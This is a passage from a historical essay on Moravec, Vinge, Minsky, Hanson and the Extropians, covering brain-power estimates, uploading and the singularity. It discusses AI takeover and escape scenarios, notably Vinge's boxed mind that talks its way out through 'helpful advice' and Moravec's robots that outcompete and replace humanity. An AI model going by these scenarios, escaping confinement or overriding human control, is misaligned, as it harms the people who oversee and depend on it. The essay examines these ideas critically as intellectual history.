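The target had become ten times harder, but the date hardly moved because computers were improving faster. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he said that the 1988 figure had come from counting neurons, but a neuron count alone would have given 1 trillion, a hundredth of the figure he got from volume. Even a hundredfold error changes the forecast only modestly, by about 13 years at the 1988 rate of progress or less than seven with yearly doubling.

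The method assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, and that a program can imitate groups of neurons without simulating each one. The 1998 figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduced the combined function of about a thousand neurons.

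Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions a second to do the same, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and he counted this as support. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If Kasparov applied only one part in 3,000, the same result would imply a brain 100 times as powerful as Moravec estimated.

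Predicting when the hardware will exist also doesn't predict when a machine mind will, since someone has to write the software. Many AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away because the field had achieved so little in fifty years. Moravec replied that AI had hardly been given a fair trial. From 1960 to 1990, the typical AI program ran at about 1 million instructions a second, because researchers bought cheaper machines as prices fell. If he was right, the IBM 704, which Minsky had thought might need only more memory, was more than 100 million times too slow.

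His hardware forecast held up well. By 2025 a top graphics card for a home computer could do about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. This confirms his extrapolation of computer prices, but not his figure for the brain.

### The transmigration operation

Moravec hoped to live for a very long time, and he disliked the thought of spending it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He did not think genetic engineering would let people keep up, because they would still be made of protein, which survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and their neurons would still be far slower than electronics. Putting a human brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before. He therefore proposed taking the mind out of the brain. *Mind Children* describes one version of the operation.

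1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is fully conscious, and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, recording the chemical structure and the signals that pass between neurons. From these measurements the surgeon writes a program that imitates the layer.
3. A computer beside the patient runs the program on the same inputs as the living tissue. The surgeon compares the two sets of outputs and adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
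4. The patient presses a button, and electrodes replace the layer's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's. The patient presses and releases the button until satisfied that it makes no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue and starts on the next one. This continues until the skull is empty.
6. The surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient's eyes open in a new artificial body.

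In the 1976 version, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons and the patient tests each clump. Forty billion neurons would make 400 million clumps, and testing each for one second would take more than twelve years. Working in layers avoids this problem.

The procedure is gradual so that the patient never loses consciousness and can check every step. The mathematician Roger Penrose called the passage one of the book's "more horrific" ones in *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990), his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that a person might well not notice losing a small part of the brain, and that as the surgeon removed more, less and less of the patient would be left to notice anything. Awareness could fade away completely, whatever the computer went on to do.

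The button cannot rule this out, because if the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has. Moravec's closest reply, like Minsky's to the philosophers, was to judge a mind by what it does. He wrote in 1998 that the engineers who knew a robot's workings best would be the last to admit that it had a mind, and that a human brain does not look intelligent under a microscope either. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a mechanism can't be intelligent, but Penrose was asking whether the patient would still be there to experience anything.

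Penrose also complained that Moravec had taken one side of an open dispute without telling his readers it existed. Moravec assumed that thinking and consciousness are both forms of computation. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can imitate. Leithauser made a similar complaint, although he thought most experts would probably agree with Moravec. The dispute matters beyond the surgery because, if Searle is right, machines that feel nothing could take over from humanity.

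### Pattern identity

Even if the program were conscious, it might be a new person who wrongly believed they had been the patient. Moravec took up this objection in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986). He called the view behind it body identity, which defines a person by the material of their body. His alternative, pattern identity, defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and he dismissed the rest as "mere jelly".

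Moravec illustrated the body and pattern views of identity with a matter transmitter, a machine from science fiction that scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the information to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. On the body view, the machine kills the traveller and creates an impostor, while on the pattern view the traveller arrives safely. He compared a person to a sentence printed in a thousand copies of a book. All the copies carry one message, which survives until the last copy is gone and nobody remembers it.

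If two receivers pick up the signal, both duplicates are the traveller at first, but they become different people as their experiences diverge. So Moravec held that killing one of them on arrival destroys nobody, while killing one a year later is the murder of a unique human being. Similarly, a person who died a week after making a backup would lose only about a week of themselves.

This is consistent, but it is hard to accept for the duplicate who dies on arrival, who is conscious and wants to live just as much as the other one. Moravec attributed such reluctance to instincts left over from a time when each person had only one copy, and he compared it to a fear of flying. But a nervous passenger is mistaken because the plane will almost certainly land safely, whereas people disagree about whether the person who dies as the duplicate survives at all.

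Moravec's account of life after the operation raises another difficulty for anyone who wants to live forever, because they would not stay the same person for long. An uploaded mind could run a thousand times faster, make copies of itself and merge its memories with those of other people. Since others would often have better knowledge and skills, people would keep replacing their own with better ones. He wrote that in the long run they would remember mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of a separate self would become fuzzy. This would also happen to "the egomaniacs among us", to whom he had offered the operation in 1976.

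### The case for machine successors

Moravec expected machines to take over mainly because they would outcompete people, an argument he had largely worked out by 1978. He argued that once machines were as clever as people, they would be cheaper to build and maintain, would work without tiring, and could operate in places where people need expensive protection, especially space. Some would work as engineers and programmers, starting an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described. Communities with more machines per person would grow faster than others, so the human share of the population in space would approach zero.

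That last step does not require anybody to die. Moravec noted that the number of people would not necessarily fall, since the machines would multiply faster. In his 1991 account, most machines leave for the rest of the solar system and people stay on Earth in a kind of nature reserve that the machines subsidise.

He also argued that nobody could safely stop developing technology. If the United States alone stopped, it would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. If the whole human race stopped, something such as an asteroid or an unstoppable virus would eventually destroy it, and a less capable civilisation would be less able to prevent this. His argument about competition between countries is serious, but his argument about extinction compares a danger that may be millions of years away with one that he expected within decades, so it gives little reason to hurry.

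Moravec thought the outcome was good because he regarded culture, the knowledge people pass on through language, books and machines, as a more important inheritance than genes. Intelligent machines would carry on human culture without human genes. They would learn human skills and share human goals and values, so he called them "the children of our minds". Since everyone has to die anyway, he asked, shouldn't people be glad to see their culture become as capable as possible?

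This depends on the machines keeping what people care about. In one of the early essays, Moravec wrote that the machine society "probably should", for its own benefit, preserve everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes. In *The Endless Frontier* he wrote that it "will certainly" do so, without giving a further reason. He explained the machines' success by competition, which would favour whatever helped them to grow, but he did not explain why looking after human culture would help them to grow.

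Leithauser worried instead that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that humanity would become extinct on the day people became immortal. He also thought much great art would lose its force, because it relies on artist and audience sharing a fear of death. Moravec seems not to have shared these worries. He later told Platt that people had surely already played out most of the interesting possibilities in human relationships, and asked whether anyone wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera".

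### The *Wired* interview

Moravec was most direct about extinction in the 1995 interview. He told Platt that by about 2040 robots could do every job at least as well as people. Governments would tax the automated companies and share out the money, so that everyone could in effect retire at birth. Laws built into the companies' programs would keep the companies obedient.

Platt asked whether such companies would look for loopholes, as human businesses do. Moravec admitted that some might go rogue, and proposed that law-abiding companies suppress them, by force if necessary. When Platt said the arrangement still looked unstable, Moravec agreed. He said designing these machines and the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did, and that the best minds of the twenty-first century would work on it.

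Moravec also described how humans might lose control of the machines. A company moves its research into space and then goes bankrupt, leaving its machines unsupervised. They become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", evolve rapidly through competition and turn the matter around them into computers. Eventually they spread back towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He put the chance that his overall projection was right at 50 percent or more.

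Platt called this humanity's demise, but Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and their arrival would be no more an extinction than the replacement of one generation by the next. The analogy is weak if the robots would kill people for the materials in their bodies, since children do not usually do this to their parents. Moravec also expected the machines to be interested in people as their ancestors, much as people are interested in the origins of life. That interest might not protect people, since those who study the origins of life still kill microbes in their own homes.

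Moravec's other comfort was resurrection. In 1995 he told Platt, as though it were fairly routine, that the machines would be able to trace the movements of atoms back through time and re-create every person who had ever lived inside a simulation. Penrose had already called this idea "a total misconception" in 1990. He wrote that no increase in computing power would make it possible, and that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to begin.

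Platt then asked about the rights of people who did not want any of this. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec answered. He said the free market would let them choose whether to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious, and he thought they would want each of them. However, a person who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the end of the human race, and a neighbour who refuses to buy one would face the same end. Moravec also said that progress is "inflicted on people", and that he and others like him had about as much influence over it as mosquitoes pushing a boulder. If so, the market would not give anyone a real choice about the outcome.

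Other scientists were divided. Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vinge told Platt that Moravec was beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, adding that he meant it as praise.

### *Robot*, 1999

Bantam announced Moravec's second book for early 1994 as *The Age of Mind*, but in 1995 he was still looking for a publisher. Oxford University Press eventually published it as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. It has the higher estimate of the brain's computing power and a fuller account of how robots would develop.

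He had already sketched that development in 1991, in four generations. First-generation robots, from about 2000 to 2010, would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. The second generation would learn from success and failure, as a small mammal does. From about 2020, robots would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before attempting them. A robot that kept banging its elbow while cooking in the simulation could learn to use the other arm before it entered the real kitchen. The fourth generation, from about 2030, would add human-level reasoning. His later article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots would start to rival human intelligence, some twenty years after he expected home computers to be fast enough.

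Moravec also compared human abilities to a landscape to describe the order in which machines would overtake people. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power was a flood that covered the low ground first. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century, and he advised people to build arks.

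The order follows from his paradox, since the peaks are the abilities that evolution has worked on longest. It fits the slow progress of household robots better than the progress of conversation, because computers mastered this form of social interaction long before they could reliably clean a bathroom. In *Robots Rising*, an interview that Molloy (2001) reposted to the Extropians' email list, Moravec told doubters to wait and see. He promised another book in 2008 and expected the first specialised robots to be crawling around many homes by then. Robot vacuum cleaners did reach many homes by that year, but the general-purpose robots he had predicted for 2010 did not.

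## Vernor Vinge and the 1993 singularity essay

Moravec and Vinge both gave keynote talks at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge's paper for the meeting was a warning as well as a forecast. He expected greater-than-human intelligence sooner than Moravec did.

Vinge came to the subject from teaching and fiction. He had a doctorate in mathematics and taught at San Diego State from 1972 to 2000, according to SCIFI.radio (2024). He published his first story in 1965 and followed it a year later with "Bookworm, Run!", in which experimenters give a chimpanzee human intelligence. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, in the year of the NASA talk.

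### *True Names* and Minsky's afterword

In the late 1970s the university acquired a small computer with a few dial-in lines, and Vinge bought a screen and modem to work from home. One day a stranger messaged him through a program called Talk. Each tried to find out who the other was, until Vinge said he was a personality simulator and signed off. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, he told Kelly (1995) that he felt he had just lived a science fiction story.

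He turned it into *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a simulated world and hide their real identities from one another. They face government agents and the Mailman, a mysterious intelligence that wants power over the real world. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, credits the story with inspiring a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways.

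Minsky wrote an afterword for the November 1984 edition of *True Names*. In a version dated that October, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), he predicted that programming as people knew it would end. People would describe what they wanted, and large programs that understood their intentions would write the code. He thought this would be dangerous even if the programs worked well. Someone who lets a servant decide how to reach a goal may learn too late that the servant misunderstood it, as in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. People also deceive themselves about what they want, because nobody has a single, pure set of wishes that only needs to be expressed clearly.

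Minsky reserved the phrase "ultimate risk" for programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to build them partly out of laziness, to avoid the work of deciding what they wanted. His warning about a slip in design referred to these machines. Eight years after McCarthy complained about Minsky's reliance on novelists, Minsky again took his examples from fiction, including HAL and the Mailman. But his argument doesn't depend on these stories, because it rests on how hard it is to state a goal completely.

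### From a 1982 panel to the novels

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a 900-word piece about it in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also wrote that a science fiction writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

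In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided the problem by leaving the event out. The characters missed humanity's disappearance in the twenty-third century because they were sealed inside force fields where time stands still. They emerge 50 million years later and cannot explain what happened.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) relies on invented physics. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor*, the novel divides the galaxy into zones that limit intelligence. Only limited AI can exist in the region around Earth, while minds farther out can become almost godlike. This leaves room for human characters to matter. The plot is a disaster of the kind Minsky had described, in which scientists unknowingly wake an ancient power that destroys or absorbs millions of civilisations.

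### The NASA symposium

NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio held the VISION-21 symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993 to encourage thinking about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. The archive record for NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) lists four keynote speakers: Moravec, Vinge, Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger. The proceedings contain the invited talks, almost certainly including "The Universal Robot", which Moravec wrote in 1991. NASA's archive number for that paper is three after the volume's, and the paper starts on page 35.

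NASA therefore gave both men a platform, although inviting a speaker does not mean endorsing the forecast. A guest editor of *Whole Earth Review* who had read *Marooned in Realtime* soon asked Vinge for an article, and he revised the NASA paper. Kurzweil, who uses the word "singularity" differently, later posted a copy of the essay on his website as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). In 2013 *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by two leading transhumanists, reprinted the essay with notes Vinge added in 2003.

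Vinge claimed little credit for the basic idea. He told Strange Horizons, an online science fiction magazine, that people who thought about technical progress in the late twentieth century mostly ran into it independently.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
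- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge took the variety of possible routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence, since any one of the four would be enough. But they are not independent, because the first three depend heavily on better computer hardware and would all suffer if it stopped improving.

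The steady improvement of hardware was also Vinge's main evidence for the date. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to a specific range, 2005 to 2030.

A forecast of this kind needs an estimate of the brain's computing power, and experts' estimates differed enormously. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of 10 billion.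 At the rate of improvement Moravec had used in 1988, a thousandfold every twenty years, the smaller gap would close by about 2012 and the larger one around 2059. Vinge's range fits the majority view. He also expected machine minds to come only after hardware had overtaken the brain, because the software would take many false starts.

### Why progress would speed up

Vinge's argument for a runaway starts with evolution. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution by letting creatures live or die. People can imagine the result of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that could run such simulations at much higher speed would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. It could also work on its own successor, as in Good's argument.

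This is a good reason to expect faster thinking, but a weaker reason to expect everything else to speed up as much. A designer who finishes the plans for a new chip in a second must still wait for a factory to make it. Vinge allowed that the change might take only hours, as in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", but he did not work out how the physical steps could happen so quickly.

Vinge described what people might notice before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until truly productive work belonged to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades. The event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

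### Why nobody could stop it or contain it

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he argued, work toward it would continue, because each advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

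Moravec had described the same competitive pressure, which is strongest when a rival can cheat in secret. Vinge did not consider the possibility that building the machine would require huge, conspicuous facilities, in which case governments that shared the fear could inspect one another.

He then turned to Drexler, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could confine them or bind them with rules, and study their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be little more than five minutes for the masters.

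The example shows that a fast mind would have time to plan, but not that a successful plan exists. Masters who never acted on the machine's advice would be much harder to fool, but they would get nothing from the machine. The danger grows with every suggestion they follow. McCarthy gave a similar warning in 1976 about trusting a program's advice.

Vinge called a mind that merely runs faster than a human one "weakly superhuman". He expected "strong superhumanity" to be a much greater change, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If a strongly superhuman mind surpassed people as far as people surpass dogs, they could not judge whether their precautions against it were adequate.

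Vinge thought that rules built into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, were no more reliable. Rules strict enough to be safe would, in his view, make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the dangerous version. He could be wrong about the competition, because an army or a company might pay more for a machine that reliably does what it is told.

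### "Pretty bad"

The essay's subtitle is *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and its abstract includes the sentence "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge argued that people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity, then asked how bad its aftermath could be. He answered "pretty bad" and added, "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility."

Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals and suggested that superhuman minds might find uses for minds of human ability. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals inside a larger system. Others might be very like people, but with a devotion to one task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These minds might be the nearest thing left to humanity.

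Vinge could offer only one principle against this, which he remembered from Good but could not trace to a source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it. Inferiors have little to give in return, so a powerful mind would need some other reason to be kind.

### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought people could still have some influence over the course of the singularity, because their actions, even small ones, would start it. He hoped they could exert it through intelligence amplification, his term for making people more capable with computers, networks and better interfaces.

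Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in creating a human mind, so adding to people should be simpler than working out what they are and then building it. Amplification was also already happening. Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

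Some of Vinge's proposals were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Others involved connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought a link carrying just 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. Vinge wondered whether a brain could adapt to electrodes that were present as it formed, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

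Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building superhuman machines, but he conceded that he had failed. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplification would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a machine designed from scratch might be gentler. He still recommended amplification because it was practical and might give people more options.

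Vinge told Kelly that his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", but he saw a problem with it. He said that a mind that stayed the same size would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, while one that kept growing would lose its old self, like a thimble of dye poured into ever larger bodies of water until it reached the Atlantic. To him this loss began to sound like death, though Moravec had accepted it calmly.

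### How Vinge judged the forecast later

In 1995 Vinge told Kelly that if his ideas were true, the singularity would happen within fifty years, or by 2045. But in his notes of 2003 he called the narrower range still reasonable, and added what he by then considered the strongest objection, that people might never learn to write the software. He put this as a half-joking law that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, each tenfold improvement in hardware brings the same fixed gain, so making a machine a thousand times as powerful would bring only three such gains.

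By then he also distinguished a soft takeoff, which would take decades, from a hard takeoff, which would take no more than a few hundred hours. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, saw many reasons for hope in a slow change but found it very hard to be optimistic about a sudden one. He now gave amplification a clearer purpose, to help researchers keep up as events accelerated. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he defended the possibility of a hard takeoff by pointing to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the internet within minutes.

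In a 2004 talk, summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the novelist Bruce Sterling complained that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. This was a fair point about the mood of the 1990s, but it could not refute Vinge's forecast, which ran to 2030.

In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects fail, demand for faster chips disappears, and elderly enthusiasts in 2040 ask where the singularity went. He wanted research into extending human life even if superhuman machines never arrived, because he thought people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take more care of the future. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

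At the same event, he said he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity, since they might keep people as a backup that could function without a vast network. The host asked how long machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain. Vinge replied, "About four hours," according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). The backup argument is only partly reassuring, because a backup could consist of far fewer people than are alive now, with no say in how they live.

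In July 2010 Vinge addressed a conference on applications of AI. His friends kept asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) answered that he stood by his 1993 dates. Computers were keeping up with Moravec's hardware forecast, and he told the researchers at the conference that he expected them to achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for. He had also begun to compare the coming change to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, because several kinds of new mind might arrive together.

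Vinge's list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes no talk after 2013. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79 (Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)*, 2024), six years before the end of the period his forecast covered.

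## How Extropians and early singularitarians used the scientists' work, 1988 to 2000

In March 1993, the month of the NASA symposium, Moravec also had an essay in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropian movement. The magazine, then subtitled *Journal of Transhumanist Thought*, covered the possible side effects of new technologies as well as their promise. The philosopher Max More had started it in 1988, and its title was coined as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. An email list followed in 1991, and in 1992 More founded the Extropy Institute, which held its first Extro conference in 1994.

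Members did much of their arguing on the email list. In a history of ideas about AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser traces many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public to this list. Subscribers agreed to keep messages from before 1998 private, so little of the early record is available, but a few digests from 1993 survive. The digests use a calendar that starts in 1620, when Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*, his book on scientific method.

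### "Pigs in Cyberspace"

Moravec wrote his *Extropy* essay in May 1992 for a talk to the American Library Association, not for Extropians. Asbahr (1992) posted the text that October in *Hans Moravec's Speech* on Usenet, a public discussion network. In the contents list of the Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), the essay appears next to an article on electronic cash by the programmer Hal Finney, a member of the email list.

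Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, began with intelligent machines spreading through space. Once they had occupied all the free territory, he argued, they would compete by making better use of the matter they already had, until they had turned all of it into computers. He estimated how many minds this could support:

- A human brain takes up less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and a person with a simulated body and surroundings about 10<sup>18</sup>.
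- A city of a million such people takes up 10<sup>24</sup> bits.
- The solar system has about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, it could hold 10<sup>54</sup> bits, or 10<sup>30</sup> cities.

The inhabitants would sell their work for memory and computing time, and those who earned too little would shrink, disappear or merge with others. Moravec expected uploaded humans to do badly because they would have to pay for a simulated body and for translating everything around them into sights and sounds, while AIs handled the data directly. He compared an upload to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To save money, the upload would drop the simulated body and then replace parts of its own thinking with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec wrote that the final result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

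In *Mind Children*, Moravec had offered uploading as a way for people to keep up with machines. According to the essay, uploading would only delay people's replacement, which was unwelcome news for readers who hoped to live forever.

At the end of the essay, Moravec supposed that the superminds would occasionally remember the human past in such detail that the people in the memory would be alive. He thought they would replay history so many times that the present moment is almost certainly a replay. This follows only if the replayed people are conscious and outnumber the originals, and he supported the second condition only by saying that the superminds would be extremely powerful. Bostrom published a more careful argument of this kind in 2003.

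### A draft chapter on the email list

In July 1993 Moravec sent *The Age of Robots* to the list, a chapter from the book Bantam then planned to publish. It set out much the same arrangement he later described to Platt, in which obedient robot companies support people on Earth and machines compete without restraint in space.

Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who wanted to study economics, reviewed the chapter in the Extropians Digest of 26 July 1993. He thought Moravec was more careful about physics than about economics. He mainly objected that Earth and space are too alike to have such different political systems. He argued that if people could impose rules on robots on Earth, they could do so elsewhere in the solar system, and that competition fierce enough to destroy any slow-growing society in space should destroy the one on Earth too. Hanson suspected that Moravec was torn between two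 visions of the future and had put one on Earth and the other in space.

Moravec largely conceded this in the next day's Extropians Digest. He thought robots would most likely take over as soon as they could, which would end biological life. The protected Earth was clever engineering that would hold out for a while, and he intended it to last only until the next chapter.

Hanson had argued that people who diversified their investments need not become poor when robots made their labour nearly worthless. Moravec challenged this by asking what would happen to those who never invested, or who invested and lost everything. His chapter, *The Age of Robots* (1994), appeared the following April in the proceedings of the first Extro conference, which More edited.

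### Hanson and the wages of uploads

After publishing articles on uploading by David Ross and Ralph Merkle, *Extropy* printed Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson supposed that AI would be extremely hard to write, but that scientists would learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells. They could then copy a whole brain into a computer without understanding how it thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

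Such uploads could do most human jobs. Hanson mainly inferred how wages would change once workers could be copied, using the example of an upload who is a contract lawyer.

1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would need no upbringing or training and could start work immediately.
2. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own computer and pay it back from its wages.
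3. She and her copies keep making copies for as long as the wage stays above this minimum.
4. The wage for contract lawyers therefore falls almost to the lowest amount that any one such upload will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

If the computer costs $10,000 a year and she is content with $5,000 for everything else, copying continues until contract lawyers' wages fall to about $15,000, even if every other lawyer refuses to work for less than $100,000. Wages fall this far even when most uploads find the idea of copying themselves repellent, as long as a few are willing and cannot agree among themselves to keep wages up.

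This argument is strong if copying is cheap and legal. It also requires uploads to arrive before human-level AI, because otherwise employers would not need uploaded lawyers. Moravec's cyberspace essay described uploads and AIs competing from the start.

Hanson expected total wealth to rise as wages fell. For example, if wages fell by 90% while the number of workers grew a hundredfold, total wages would still be ten times higher. People who owned shares in the companies that lent to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. Hanson recommended taxing uploads to compensate everyone else, rather than banning them. But he noted in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

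Hanson also expected upload values to change. Lenders would favour capable people who were willing to work for very little and did not much mind the death of a copy, so such minds would soon make up most of the population. In July 2000, Finney (2000, *Re*) told the list that he was still concerned about the uploads' quality of life in this scenario. Hanson's paper answers this concern by arguing that the uploads would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, as parents choose the expense of children. This is less reassuring if lenders have selected the uploads for making that choice.

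Hanson argued that uploads could be kept from revolting for the same reasons that short people do not rise up and kill the tall: they have tall friends, and they would worry about which group might be next. He therefore advised societies to let uploads live and trade among ordinary people and not to treat them as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt". The argument does not apply to something like Minsky's chess machine, which would have no friends and would kill people only to use their atoms.

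Hanson drew less on Moravec than their shared subject suggests. His references include Drexler, Merkle and a novel by Platt, but nothing by Moravec. He assumed that running a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's 1988 figure. But he thanked Moravec and Vinge for comments on his drafts, and credited many of the discussions behind the paper to the Extropians' list. He expanded the subject into a book, *The Age of Em*, and a critic at Econlib (2016) complained that it contained very little about the lives of biological humans.

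### The *Journal of Transhumanism*

In 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, after political differences between the Extropy Institute and other transhumanists. The association began publishing the *Journal of Transhumanism* that March. Bostrom (1998) announced the first issue on the Extropians' mailing list and included the abstract of Moravec's paper on when hardware would match the brain. According to the contents list of the journal, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, that paper was the whole of volume 1. Volume 2 was a paper by Hanson on explosive economic growth.

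The journal also published readers' criticisms. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive, though his own upload paper had assumed that AI was very hard. But he complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. If progress depended on the computing power available to each researcher, he asked, why not sack most of them and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec replied that he was better at inventing ideas than at fighting for them.

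Ten days later Moravec produced a simple model, "loosely inspired by" Hanson's work. He started with 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that ran 100 million instructions per second and doubled in power every year. Human-level AI would take a million times as much power, so they would reach it in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year would have enough power by year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not do the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that Moravec still needed to specify how many trials were required and how the number of researchers affected them.

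Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned the estimate itself. The retina is flat and unusually specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. Sandberg's rough calculation gave 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for the brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical, but said this could make his estimate either too high or too low.

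### Bostrom's dates for superintelligence

Bostrom used the disputed figure in a paper of his own. In the abstract, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, offered a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He needed to know how much computing power would be enough, and took Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second as the lower bound. For the upper bound he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately:

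100 billion neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 250 quadrillion

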